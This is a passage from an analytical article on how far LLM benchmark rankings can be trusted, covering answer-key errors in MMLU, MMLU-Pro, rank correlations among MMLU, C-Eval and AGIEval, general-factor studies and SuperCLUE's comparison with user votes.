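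Developers can also train on large numbers of similar mock exams without using the test questions. Few would call this cheating, and students do the same.

Such training might produce results like Qwen2.5-72B's in Moonshot's comparison. The model beat DeepSeek-V3 on C-Eval, 90.9% to 90.0%, but trailed it by 21.6 points on Chinese SimpleQA. It even did slightly worse there than Llama 4 Maverick, which was ten points behind it on C-Eval. But model size could also explain these results. Qwen2.5-72B is much smaller than the other three models, and Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on size. A small model may recognise the right option without being able to recall the fact unaided. The scores alone don't distinguish exam practice from this effect, so they don't prove gaming.

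The C-Eval leaderboard has become less prominent. The C-Eval repository still directs readers to it for current results, but the home page that Huang and colleagues maintain did not mention a leaderboard in June 2026.

An independent tester can reduce developers' incentive to prepare for particular tests by choosing the tests itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fixed its list of tests before it evaluated DeepSeek V4. The model looked competitive with leading US models in DeepSeek's own report, but did worse on some tests the report had left out, including one with private software engineering tasks. The difference may reflect DeepSeek's choice of tests, the model's familiarity with public ones or weaker ability at those tasks. None of the tests CAISI names is an exam set, so the finding doesn't cast doubt on DeepSeek's C-Eval or AGIEval scores.

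### Wrong answers in the key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and published them as MMLU-Redux. They labelled each question by type of error and, where possible, found its original source to confirm the problem. A question could be unclear, have unclear options, have no right option, have several right options, or have a wrong option marked as correct.

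Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. The errors are spread very unevenly, and in virology the team found problems in 57% of the questions it checked. The team also tried to repair the errors automatically, but this was difficult even with the error types as a guide.

A model that knew everything would therefore not score 100%. Let e be the share of faulty questions and c the chance that a perfect model's answer matches the key on one of them. Its expected score is

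highest expected score = 1 − e(1 − c)

If the key marks a wrong option as correct, c is 0, because the perfect model gives the true answer and loses the mark. If no option is right and the model picks at random, c is 1/4. If two options are right and the key accepts only one, c is 1/2.

| Share of faulty questions | c = 0 | c = 1/4 | c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| 6.49% (MMLU) | 93.5% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
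| 10% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 57% (virology) | 43.0% | 57.3% | 71.5% |

With a mix of these faults, a perfect model should score between 93.5% and 96.8% on MMLU. Unclear questions could raise that maximum, since a model may still get the mark by guessing what the examiner meant. Claude Opus 4's 92.9% is just below this range, so MMLU has almost nothing left to measure in a model of that strength. A score well above the range would be suspicious, because a model can reliably match a wrong key only if it has seen the key or makes the same mistake as the examiner.

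Faulty questions mattered much less in 2020, when GPT-3 lost 56.1 points on MMLU and errors in the test could account for at most 6.5 of them. Claude Opus 4 lost 7.1 points, and the same errors could explain 3.2 to 6.5 of them. Roughly half or more of a strong model's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the test.

Scores on MMLU-Redux suggest the effect is somewhat smaller in practice. The seven chat models in Moonshot's comparison averaged 90.1% on MMLU and 91.9% on MMLU-Redux, a rise of 1.8 points. If they had picked at random on the faulty questions, the rise should have been about 4.3 points. The smaller rise implies that they matched the key on about two thirds of those questions. Many of the questions may have been unclear but still answerable, or the models may have learned the faulty key. The comparison is rough, because MMLU-Redux gives every subject the same number of questions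 and MMLU doesn't.

MMLU-Redux results also vary between laboratories. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers three of the base models that Moonshot tested.

| Base model | MMLU, Moonshot / Qwen, % | MMLU-Redux, Moonshot / Qwen, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.1 / 87.2 | 89.5 / 86.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.9 / 85.2 | 88.2 / 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1 / 86.1 | 87.8 / 83.9 |

The two laboratories' scores agree within 0.3 points on MMLU but differ by 3.4 to 4.1 on the corrected version, MMLU-Redux. This is possibly because Gema and colleagues originally labelled the errors without correcting the answer key, so testers had to decide whether to drop the faulty questions, correct them or leave them in. An MMLU-Redux score means little unless the reader knows which option the tester chose, and comparing Moonshot's score for one model with Qwen's for another could easily reverse the models'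 order.

C-Eval is harder to audit, because outsiders have official answers only to its 1,606 development and validation questions. Keeping the other 12,342 answers secret guards against memorisation but also hides any mistakes in them. Kimi K2.5 scored 94.0% on C-Eval, so faulty questions can have lowered its score by at most six points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 84.4% on AGIEval, which gives a limit of 15.6 points there. The true effect is probably well below both limits, since these models must also make some mistakes of their own. Zhong and colleagues corrected errors in AGIEval's first answer key in version 1.1, but the corrections do not show how many remain.

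### MMLU-Pro and its successors

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made *MMLU-Pro* by removing MMLU questions that most of the small models they tested could answer, adding harder ones from other sources and raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. Random guessing scores 10% with ten options, compared with 25% with four. A model that can answer 80% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score 85% with four options and 82% with ten. Extra options also give a model with partial knowledge more wrong answers to choose from.

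Reasoning helps more on MMLU-Pro than on its predecessor. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the version of Qwen3-32B that reasons at length scored 7.2 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the version that answers directly, 79.1% to 71.9%. The difference on MMLU-Redux was 5.2 points. Part of the larger gain on MMLU-Pro may come from the lower starting score, which left more room to improve.

For base models, MMLU-Pro still separates generations well. DeepSeek tested V3.2 and V4-Pro with the same software and settings.

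| Test | V3.2-Base, % | V4-Pro-Base, % | Gain, points | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.8 | 90.1 | 2.3 | 19% |
| C-Eval | 90.4 | 93.1 | 2.7 | 28% |
| AGIEval | 80.1 | 83.1 | 3.0 | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 | 23% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 55.2 | 26.9 | 38% |

V4-Pro removed a similar share of its predecessor's mistakes on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Its eight-point gain on MMLU-Pro is much larger than its gain on MMLU mainly because the predecessor made more mistakes on the harder test. The larger gain is still easier to distinguish from sampling error, which doesn't grow in proportion. If we treat the scores as independent, the MMLU gain is about six standard errors and the MMLU-Pro gain about 13.

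Most of that advantage has disappeared among the leading chat models. The scores below are from Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines.

| Chat model | C-Eval, % | MMLU-Redux, % | MMLU-Pro, % | SuperGPQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4 | 95.9 | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 89.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.0 | 94.9 | 87.8 | 70.4 |
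| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 95.0 | 87.4 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 87.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.7 | 92.8 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Range, points | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The range of MMLU-Pro scores is only one point wider than the range of MMLU-Redux scores. Sampling error on MMLU-Pro is about 0.6 points either way at this level, so Gemini's score is distinguishable from Qwen3-Max-Thinking's but not from Claude's. Such narrow ranges also weaken the correlation between any two of these tests. All six models now have successors, which will probably have even less room to improve their scores.

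The newest model cards have moved on to GPQA Diamond and HLE, both of which OpenCompass also uses. Like MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond already produces scores too close together to separate the top models. In the tables for Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, every model scores between 91.0% and 94.1%. The test has only 198 questions, so the sampling error is about 3.6 points either way, and the whole range could be chance.

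HLE scores are further from full marks, between 41.4% and 53.3%, but the two laboratories disagree on the order of the same models. Qwen puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, 47.2% to 45.7%, while Kimi puts Claude ahead, 49.8% to 44.5%. Kimi says it used the full set of questions, some of which have images, but Qwen's table gives only the name HLE. If Qwen used only the text questions, the two laboratories tested the models on different sets of questions.

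## How far the exam rankings agree with one another

Two exams can easily rank models differently when the scores are only a few points apart, as they now are at the top of MMLU and C-Eval. How well the rankings from MMLU, C-Eval and AGIEval agree therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. The three exams give similar rankings when the comparison includes both weak and strong models, but C-Eval and the English exams may hardly agree on the order of leading chat models.

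### How the choice of models changes a correlation

The academic leaderboard in *OpenCompass* can be used to compare exam rankings because it lists 52 models and their scores on six tests, including MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a different test from MMLU, so its correlations with the other tests are not direct evidence of how MMLU correlates with them.

If the models are ranked once by their average and once by MMLU-Pro, the squared rank differences add up to 6,123. Spearman's rho is then

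rho = 1 − (6 × 6,123)/(52 × 2,703) = 0.74

For the ten models with the best averages, ranked again among themselves, the squared differences add up to 100.5, and

rho = 1 − (6 × 100.5)/(10 × 99) = 0.39

Even that figure depends on one model. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview comes first on both lists, and without it rho falls to 0.16.

This is range restriction, and it affects the whole table, not just the top.

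| Models, by place on the average | Rho between the average and MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| All 52 | 0.74 |
| 1–10 | 0.39 |
| 11–20 | 0.02 |
| 21–30 | 0.20 |
| 31–40 | 0.53 |
| 41–50 | 0.03 |

The mean for the five groups of ten is 0.23. MMLU-Pro can be used to distinguish a model near the top of the table from one near the bottom, but it predicts the order of ten adjacent models poorly.

A standard formula predicts roughly how much a correlation will shrink. If r is Pearson's correlation in the full group, and u is the standard deviation in the smaller group divided by that in the full group, then

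restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The averages have a standard deviation of 9.5 points across all 52 models and 2.2 across the top ten, so the ratio u is about 0.23. Pearson's r is about 0.70 for all 52 models, from which the range-restriction formula predicts about 0.22 for the top ten. The actual value is 0.53, mostly because of Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's large lead. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, and with ten models the actual r can easily differ from the prediction by this much.

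The approximate 95% interval for the correlation is 0.58 to 0.84 for all 52 models and −0.32 to 0.82 for the top ten, so the top-ten result is compatible with both strong agreement and no agreement. The interval comes from converting the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back.

#### Overlap, ties, outliers and related models

MMLU-Pro is one of the six tests in the average, but leaving it out lowers rho only from 0.74 to 0.67 for all models and from 0.39 to 0.37 for the top ten.

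Models with equal scores share a rank. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Kimi-K2.5 both average 78.22, for example, so each gets rank 4.5. The table has only four such ties, too few to change rho noticeably. Ties are more common on short tests, where researchers often use a version of Kendall's tau called tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(P − X)(P − Y)]

C is the number of pairs of models in the same order on both tests, D is the number in opposite orders, and P is the total number of pairs. X and Y are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second tests, respectively. Near-ties are a bigger problem in the OpenCompass table. GPT-5 scored 86.21 on MMLU-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 scored 86.20, but they are one rank apart.

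Unusual models can also lower a correlation. GPT-5-mini is 15th on the average but 50th on MMLU-Pro, probably because of a technical fault. It accounts for a fifth of the squared rank differences, and removing it raises rho from 0.74 to 0.78. DeepSeek-Chat-V3-0324, which is 45th on the average and 15th on MMLU-Pro, accounts for another 15%. Its MMLU-Pro score is much better than its AIME score, so the difference between its ranks probably reflects a real difference in abilities.

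The 52 models are also not independent, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and the makers of GLM produced half of the models, and the full set comes from about 20 developers. If each developer's models behaved alike, the table would in effect have about 20 observations, and the interval for rho would widen to roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

### Published correlations among the three exams

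The most direct evidence on how far MMLU, C-Eval and AGIEval agree comes from small models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compiled scores for 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Rho was above 0.7 for every pair among MMLU, C-Eval, AGIEval, CMMLU and ARC (school science questions).

The researchers converted each rho into a distance, √(2(1 − rho)), and grouped the closest benchmarks. The five exam sets fell into one group with GAOKAO-Bench, although GAOKAO-Bench agreed less closely with at least one of the others. Tests of the same kind didn't always agree this closely. SIQA and PIQA, which both test commonsense, had a rho of only 0.058.

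Zan and colleagues conclude that running one test from a group is enough, and give MMLU and AGIEval as examples. That is reasonable for sorting small models into rough classes, but when rho is 0.7, two tests typically rank about a quarter of all model pairs in opposite orders. The models also varied widely despite the size limit, scoring from 22.4 to 92.2 on OpenBookQA, another science test. Rankings are more likely to agree across such a wide range than among models a buyer might seriously compare.

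Zan and colleagues also report that scores for subject groups within MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU, such as STEM or the humanities, correlate very highly with the overall ranking. Each group's score is part of the overall score, so some of this agreement comes from overlap, as it does with the OpenCompass average.

For larger models, the best published figure covers only MMLU and AGIEval. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found a tau of 0.81 between the two exams' rankings of 20 randomly chosen models, using results up to January 2024. At that level of agreement, the exams put about 172 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order. With 20 models, the 95% interval for tau is roughly 0.67 to 0.90.

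Models' scores on an exam they are unlikely to have seen can also correlate closely with their MMLU scores. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) compared ten MMLU subjects with about 1,000 questions from a Spanish university's entrance exams, translated into English. Pearson's r was 0.98, and the published p-value implies that the comparison included 11 or 12 models. If leaked questions had raised some models' MMLU scores much more than others', the correlation should have been lower. But models may have seen similar questions elsewhere, as the paper acknowledges, and leakage that helped every model equally would not have lowered the correlation.

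### The same base models on all three exams

Model developers often report all three exams for several base models, which allows a more recent comparison. Moonshot's 2025 scores for four base models give these ranks:

| Base model | MMLU | C-Eval | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 4 | 4 |

MMLU and AGIEval put the models in the same order, so their rho is 1. C-Eval swaps DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The squared differences between C-Eval and either of the other exams add up to 2, which gives

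rho = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8

With only four models, the approximate confidence interval for a rho of 0.8 is −0.7 to almost 1. MMLU and AGIEval rank the four models in the same order, but two random rankings would also match one time in 24. Without Llama 4 Maverick, which came last on all three exams, rho between C-Eval and either of the others falls to 0.5.

DeepSeek tested three of its base models on the exams in 2026, using the same settings for each. V4-Pro came first, V4-Flash second and V3.2 third on all three exams, so the rank correlation (rho) between every pair of exams is 1. This is weak evidence that the exams agree, because an unrelated exam would match a given order of three models one time in six, and later models from one developer tend to improve on everything.

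*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report on a Chinese model, lists scores that rank Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick in that order on both MMLU and C-Eval. This is probably not independent evidence that the two exams agree, because the report attributes only GLM-4.5's own scores to its makers' software, and Kimi K2's scores on both exams and Llama 4 Maverick's on C-Eval are identical to Moonshot's.

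#### Six leading chat models

The level of agreement is very different for the six chat models in Qwen's 2026 model card for Qwen3.5. The card lists scores for C-Eval and MMLU-Redux, the corrected version of MMLU.

| Chat model | C-Eval rank | MMLU-Redux rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
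| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 54, so

rho = 1 − (6 × 54)/(6 × 35) = −0.54

C-Eval's rho with MMLU-Pro is also negative, at −0.43, while MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro have a rho of 0.94. The two English exams share a language, many questions and the same developer's test settings, so their high agreement isn't surprising.

The negative correlation is only weak evidence that C-Eval and MMLU-Redux rank leading models in opposite ways, because its interval runs from −0.94 to 0.48 and the top four models on C-Eval are within one point of each other. But it does show that a high correlation among 52 small models is a poor predictor of how closely the two rankings agree for six strong ones.

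Sampling error weakens such comparisons further. If the true correlation between two tests is r, the observed one will be about

observed r = r × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the tests' reliabilities, the shares of the variation in scores that come from real differences between models. Among these six models, C-Eval scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The standard error is about 0.7 points on the validation questions and 0.2 on the full test. C-Eval's reliability would therefore be about 0.7 with the validation questions and 0.97 with the full test. In the first case, even perfect agreement with an error-free exam would produce a correlation of only about 0.84.

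### How BenchBench measures agreement

Perlitz and colleagues studied agreement between benchmarks using more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models, then released BenchBench, software for comparing benchmarks. In one analysis, they compared rankings of different numbers of models, chosen either at random or from neighbouring places in the ranking. Benchmarks agreed less on neighbouring models, especially in small groups, and almost never agreed on the top three.

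Agreement also varied with the strength of the models. Mean tau was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 among the mid-level ones and around 0.3 among the strongest. Scores were most spread out among the weakest models, which may explain why the rankings agreed most on them.

The number of models affects how stable the result is. With only a few, the standard deviation of tau across random selections of models approached 0.25, so the same two benchmarks could agree strongly on one set of six models and hardly at all on another.

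Agreement also depends on the reference, which is the benchmark used for comparison. AGIEval's tau ranged from 0.66 to 0.83. It was highest with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and was 0.78 with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. MMLU's tau with that leaderboard was 0.81, but part of this agreement arises because the leaderboard's score includes MMLU.

Reported agreement also depends on which correlation coefficient researchers choose. Across many pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's r was roughly 0.86 × Kendall's tau + 0.21. The tau of 0.81 between MMLU and AGIEval thus corresponds to an r of about 0.91. A study that calls anything above 0.8 "high agreement" can often reach that level by reporting r instead of tau.

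BenchBench measures how well a benchmark agrees with a reference that combines several benchmarks, using at least ten randomly selected models. It counts the benchmark as agreeing unless its agreement is more than one standard deviation below the mean for other benchmarks. Together, these steps reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Because the threshold is relative, most benchmarks would still pass even if all of them agreed poorly with the reference.

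In *Benchmark^2*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure to 11 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro had a mean tau of 0.65 with four other tests, and SuperGPQA had 0.79. Two of the other tests measure instruction following and one measures emotional intelligence, so a knowledge exam shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly, and MMLU-Pro's lower figure doesn't mean it is a worse exam.

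### Evidence for one general factor

Scores on many benchmarks correlate, so researchers have asked whether a single underlying quantity accounts for most of the differences between models. They borrow methods from intelligence research, where Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

One method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains this share of the variation:

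share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If four tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, their first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance. A general factor can therefore make the tests seem to agree more than they do, since a correlation of 0.5 still allows many differences in rank.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and its average loading (the correlation between a test and the factor) was 0.81. Two tests with that loading would correlate at 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, if they shared only that factor.

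*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the general factor to predict new results. The researchers collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming. With these components, the researchers could predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

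Recent studies report similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five tests. MMLU was the test most closely related to that component.

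*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) used differences between 29 models' results on Stanford's HELM tests to work out what the models' abilities are. It found three related factors rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the largest part of the variance that the tests shared, but only 33% of it. It correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

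| Analysis | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | General factor, 65.6% |
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | HELM | Three factors, the largest 33% of shared variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
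| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

The percentages come from different methods, so their order doesn't show which tests have the most in common. Most of these analyses also combine weak and strong models, which raises the correlations.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, so the first component would typically explain around 60% even if the tests were unrelated. Specialisation is plausible, and the OpenCompass table includes models that are much better at mathematics than at knowledge, but this drop is very weak evidence for it.

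### Whether the factor is an ability

Model size could make exam rankings agree even if the exams measure different abilities. If large models do better than small ones on everything, any two exams will correlate across models of different sizes. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older.

There is strong evidence that size has an effect. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). In the HELM analysis, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The study of 591 models also found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, though the gains shrank as models grew.

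A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains among models of the same size. If two exams correlate at r, and each correlates at s with size, then

partial r = (r − s²) / (1 − s²)

If r is 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.64 when s is 0.85, but only 0.14 when s is 0.94. In the first case, scores on the two exams still agree a good deal after adjusting for size. The same correlation between two exams can therefore mean different things, depending on how closely scores follow size. None of the published correlations between MMLU, C-Eval and AGIEval above adjusts for size.

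Parameter count alone can't explain the agreement. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V3.2 has 671 billion, but V4-Flash scored higher on all three exams. Ruan and colleagues found that model families also differed in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability. Even within a family, larger models sometimes fail questions that smaller ones get right. The figures that Qian and colleagues give for MMLU-Pro imply that this happened in about 8.5% of comparisons, though lucky guesses probably account for some of these cases.

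As Krakauer points out, most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers also work to improve their scores on well-known tests. Either could produce a general factor even if no single ability underlies the scores.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that people's scores on different mental tests could correlate without any general ability, because the tests draw on some of the same skills. If two exams each draw on 100 independent, equally important skills and share 80 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.8. Exams in law, medicine and chemistry all require reading a question, comparing options and following an instruction, so their scores could correlate even if knowledge in the three fields were unrelated.

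Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate version of each model on each benchmark's practice data before testing it, which produced 1,464 versions. Mean tau between the benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. For Natural Questions Open, a factual question set, mean tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

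Unequal preparation seems to cause much of the disagreement between benchmarks. Some models may know the material but be less used to a test's format, and a little training removes that disadvantage. After this training, the first component explained 86% of the variation.

This is evidence for one dominant factor, which may not be a single ability. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the differences that remain between them after equal preparation could largely be due to size. The study also didn't include MMLU, C-Eval or AGIEval.

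Whether the general factor is an ability or a consequence of size may not matter to someone choosing a model, because a model that does better on everything is the better choice either way. It matters more to someone using an exam score to predict the result of a test that nobody has run. If the rankings agree because larger models do better on every exam, an MMLU score predicts little about which of two equally large models will do better on C-Eval.

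### Where Chinese and English exams disagree

Llama 4 Maverick's relative performance differs most between the exams. In Moonshot's tests, it scored 2.2 points below DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU and 9.1 points below it on C-Eval. Points are hard to compare across exams of different difficulty, so the share of wrong answers is a better measure. Llama got 17% more questions wrong than DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU and 91% more on C-Eval.

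Language may not be the whole reason. Llama also got 76% more questions wrong on AGIEval, which Zhong and colleagues designed with tasks in both Chinese and English. A weakness in Chinese could explain that gap if almost all of it came from the Chinese tasks, but if Llama was also far behind on the English tasks, some other weakness must have contributed. Moonshot's overall score doesn't show which was the case.

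Llama came last on both exams, but ranks did change among the six chat models in Qwen's comparison. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, both Chinese, each placed four ranks higher on C-Eval than on MMLU-Redux, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each placed three lower. Qwen3-Max-Thinking was 2.8 points behind Claude on MMLU-Redux but 1.5 points ahead on C-Eval.

#### Language or local knowledge

A low C-Eval score can reflect poor Chinese, missing knowledge of China or less practice with Chinese exams. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a Swedish study, helps to separate local knowledge from language. It ranked 29 models on two Swedish tests and compared each ranking with one from a stand-in based on MMLU. For a school exam, mostly on science and medicine, the two rankings had a tau-b of 0.89, meaning about 5% of model pairs changed order. For a set of Swedish facts, mostly cultural trivia, tau-b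 was 0.51 and about 25% of pairs changed order.

If the same holds in Chinese, C-Eval's physics and medicine questions should rank models much as MMLU does, but its questions on Chinese history and tour guiding should rank them differently. In 2023, GLM-130B scored higher than ChatGPT in Chinese history but far lower in computing, which fits this pattern.

Commonsense questions produce a similar split. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) tested 12 Chinese-oriented and seven English-oriented models on everyday knowledge, some of it global and some specific to China. On the global questions, LLaMA-2-70B beat every Chinese-oriented model of up to 20 billion parameters except Qwen-14B. On the China-specific questions, it did worse than many Chinese-oriented models with only 6 or 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 ranked first on the global questions and second on the China-specific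 ones, behind Qwen-72B. These aren't exam questions, and the models are now old, but the results suggest a very strong model can partly make up for less local knowledge.

More Chinese training text doesn't always raise a model's score on Chinese exams. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports that Chinese-Mixtral, a version of the European model Mixtral trained further on Chinese text, scored lower than the original on both C-Eval and CMMLU. Instruction training then raised Chinese-Mixtral's CMMLU score from 42.5% to 50.0% without examples in the prompt, but only from 51.0% to 53.0% with them. Much of the 7.5-point gain probably came from handling the questions better, since examples alone raised the score to 51.0% before instruction training.

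Practice with exams could therefore explain part of the Chinese models' advantage on C-Eval. Researchers could test this with Zhang and colleagues' method, by training Chinese and foreign models on the same Chinese practice exams and then comparing their ranks on C-Eval and MMLU. If the foreign models caught up in physics but not in Chinese history, missing local knowledge would be the better explanation. If they caught up in both, preparation would account for much of the original gap.

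## How exam rankings compare with judged answers and user preference

An exam ranking is useful to a buyer mainly if the models near the top are also the ones people prefer. Researchers have checked this by comparing exam scores with LLM judges' verdicts and users' votes. MMLU scores predict votes fairly well when the models differ widely in strength, while AGIEval scores did worse in the one large comparison that included them. The 2023 SuperCLUE paper argued that multiple-choice scores can't substitute for user preference, but it has too little data to settle the question.

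### The same questions in two formats

In SuperCLUE's 2023 edition, each multiple-choice question in CLOSE has the same stem as a first-turn question in OPEN, the open-ended part, so a difference in topics can't explain any difference in how the two parts rank models. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two parts among eight Chinese models.

| Model | CLOSE, % | Rank | OPEN first questions, % | Rank | d² |
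|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 60.67 | 1 | 65.32 | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.67 | 2 | 42.33 | 5 | 9 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.24 | 3 | 51.19 | 4 | 1 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 56.67 | 4.5 | 57.09 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Ziya-13B | 56.67 | 4.5 | 29.05 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 360 Brain | 56.38 | 6 | 28.91 | 7 | 1 |
| SparkDesk | 55.67 | 7 | 59.52 | 2 | 25 |
| MOSS | 41.00 | 8 | 27.00 | 8 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 40.5, which gives a rho of 0.518 by the short formula. The exact calculation accounts for the tie and gives the published 0.515 (p = 0.19). With eight models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.90, so the result is compatible with both no agreement and very close agreement.

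SparkDesk accounts for 25 of the 40.5. It came seventh on CLOSE and second on OPEN, but its CLOSE score was only two points, or six answers out of 300, below second-placed ChatGLM2-6B's. Apart from MOSS, the models' CLOSE scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, while the standard error of each score is about 2.9. The order from second to seventh place on CLOSE is therefore largely luck, so no other test could be expected to reproduce it.

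Xu and colleagues concluded that closed-ended questions don't separate models well. These 300 questions don't, but that may be as much because there are so few of them as because of their format. On a test as long as MMLU, a two-point gap between models would be fairly clear.

The study also tested GPT-4, Claude-instant and RWKV-world-7B, a small open model. On both parts, GPT-4 came first, Claude-instant second and RWKV last. Adding them to the eight Chinese models raises rho from 0.52 to 0.82, although the squared rank differences still add up to 40.5. The two parts still put the same eight pairs of models in opposite orders, but now out of 55 pairs instead of 28. This is the reverse of range restriction, because the added models widen the range of ability. The same data could therefore be reported as showing poor or good agreement, depending on whether these three models are included.

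### Which scores predicted the users' votes

Xu and colleagues then compared each part with CArena, their collection of users' votes. They reported a Pearson correlation of 0.795 for CLOSE, 0.875 for OPEN's first questions and 0.899 for its follow-ups. A mixture of 49% CLOSE and 51% follow-ups had the highest correlation, 0.940. They concluded that the two formats complement each other.

The paper gives vote results for seven models, but its correlations evidently use only five: MiniMax, ChatGLM-130B, ChatGLM2-6B, Ziya-13B and MOSS. Correlations calculated from those five match all four published figures to the fourth decimal place, and the paper lists the same five as taking part in its voting site. Including the other two, Claude-instant and RWKV, changes the correlations.

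| Score compared with users' votes | Five models, as published | All seven models | All seven, with RWKV's votes at 43.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| OPEN, first questions | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| OPEN, follow-ups | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Published mixture | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The last column is there because RWKV's vote result looks wrong. The paper reports that RWKV won or tied 80.15% of its votes overall, but its rates in the ten categories of request range from 23.5% to 65.2%. If those categories covered all the votes, the overall rate couldn't exceed 65.2%, so either the overall figure is a mistake or most of RWKV's votes fell outside them. The other six models have no such discrepancy. If we replace RWKV's overall rate with the simple mean of its category rates, 43.5%, CLOSE goes from the worst predictor of the votes to the best.

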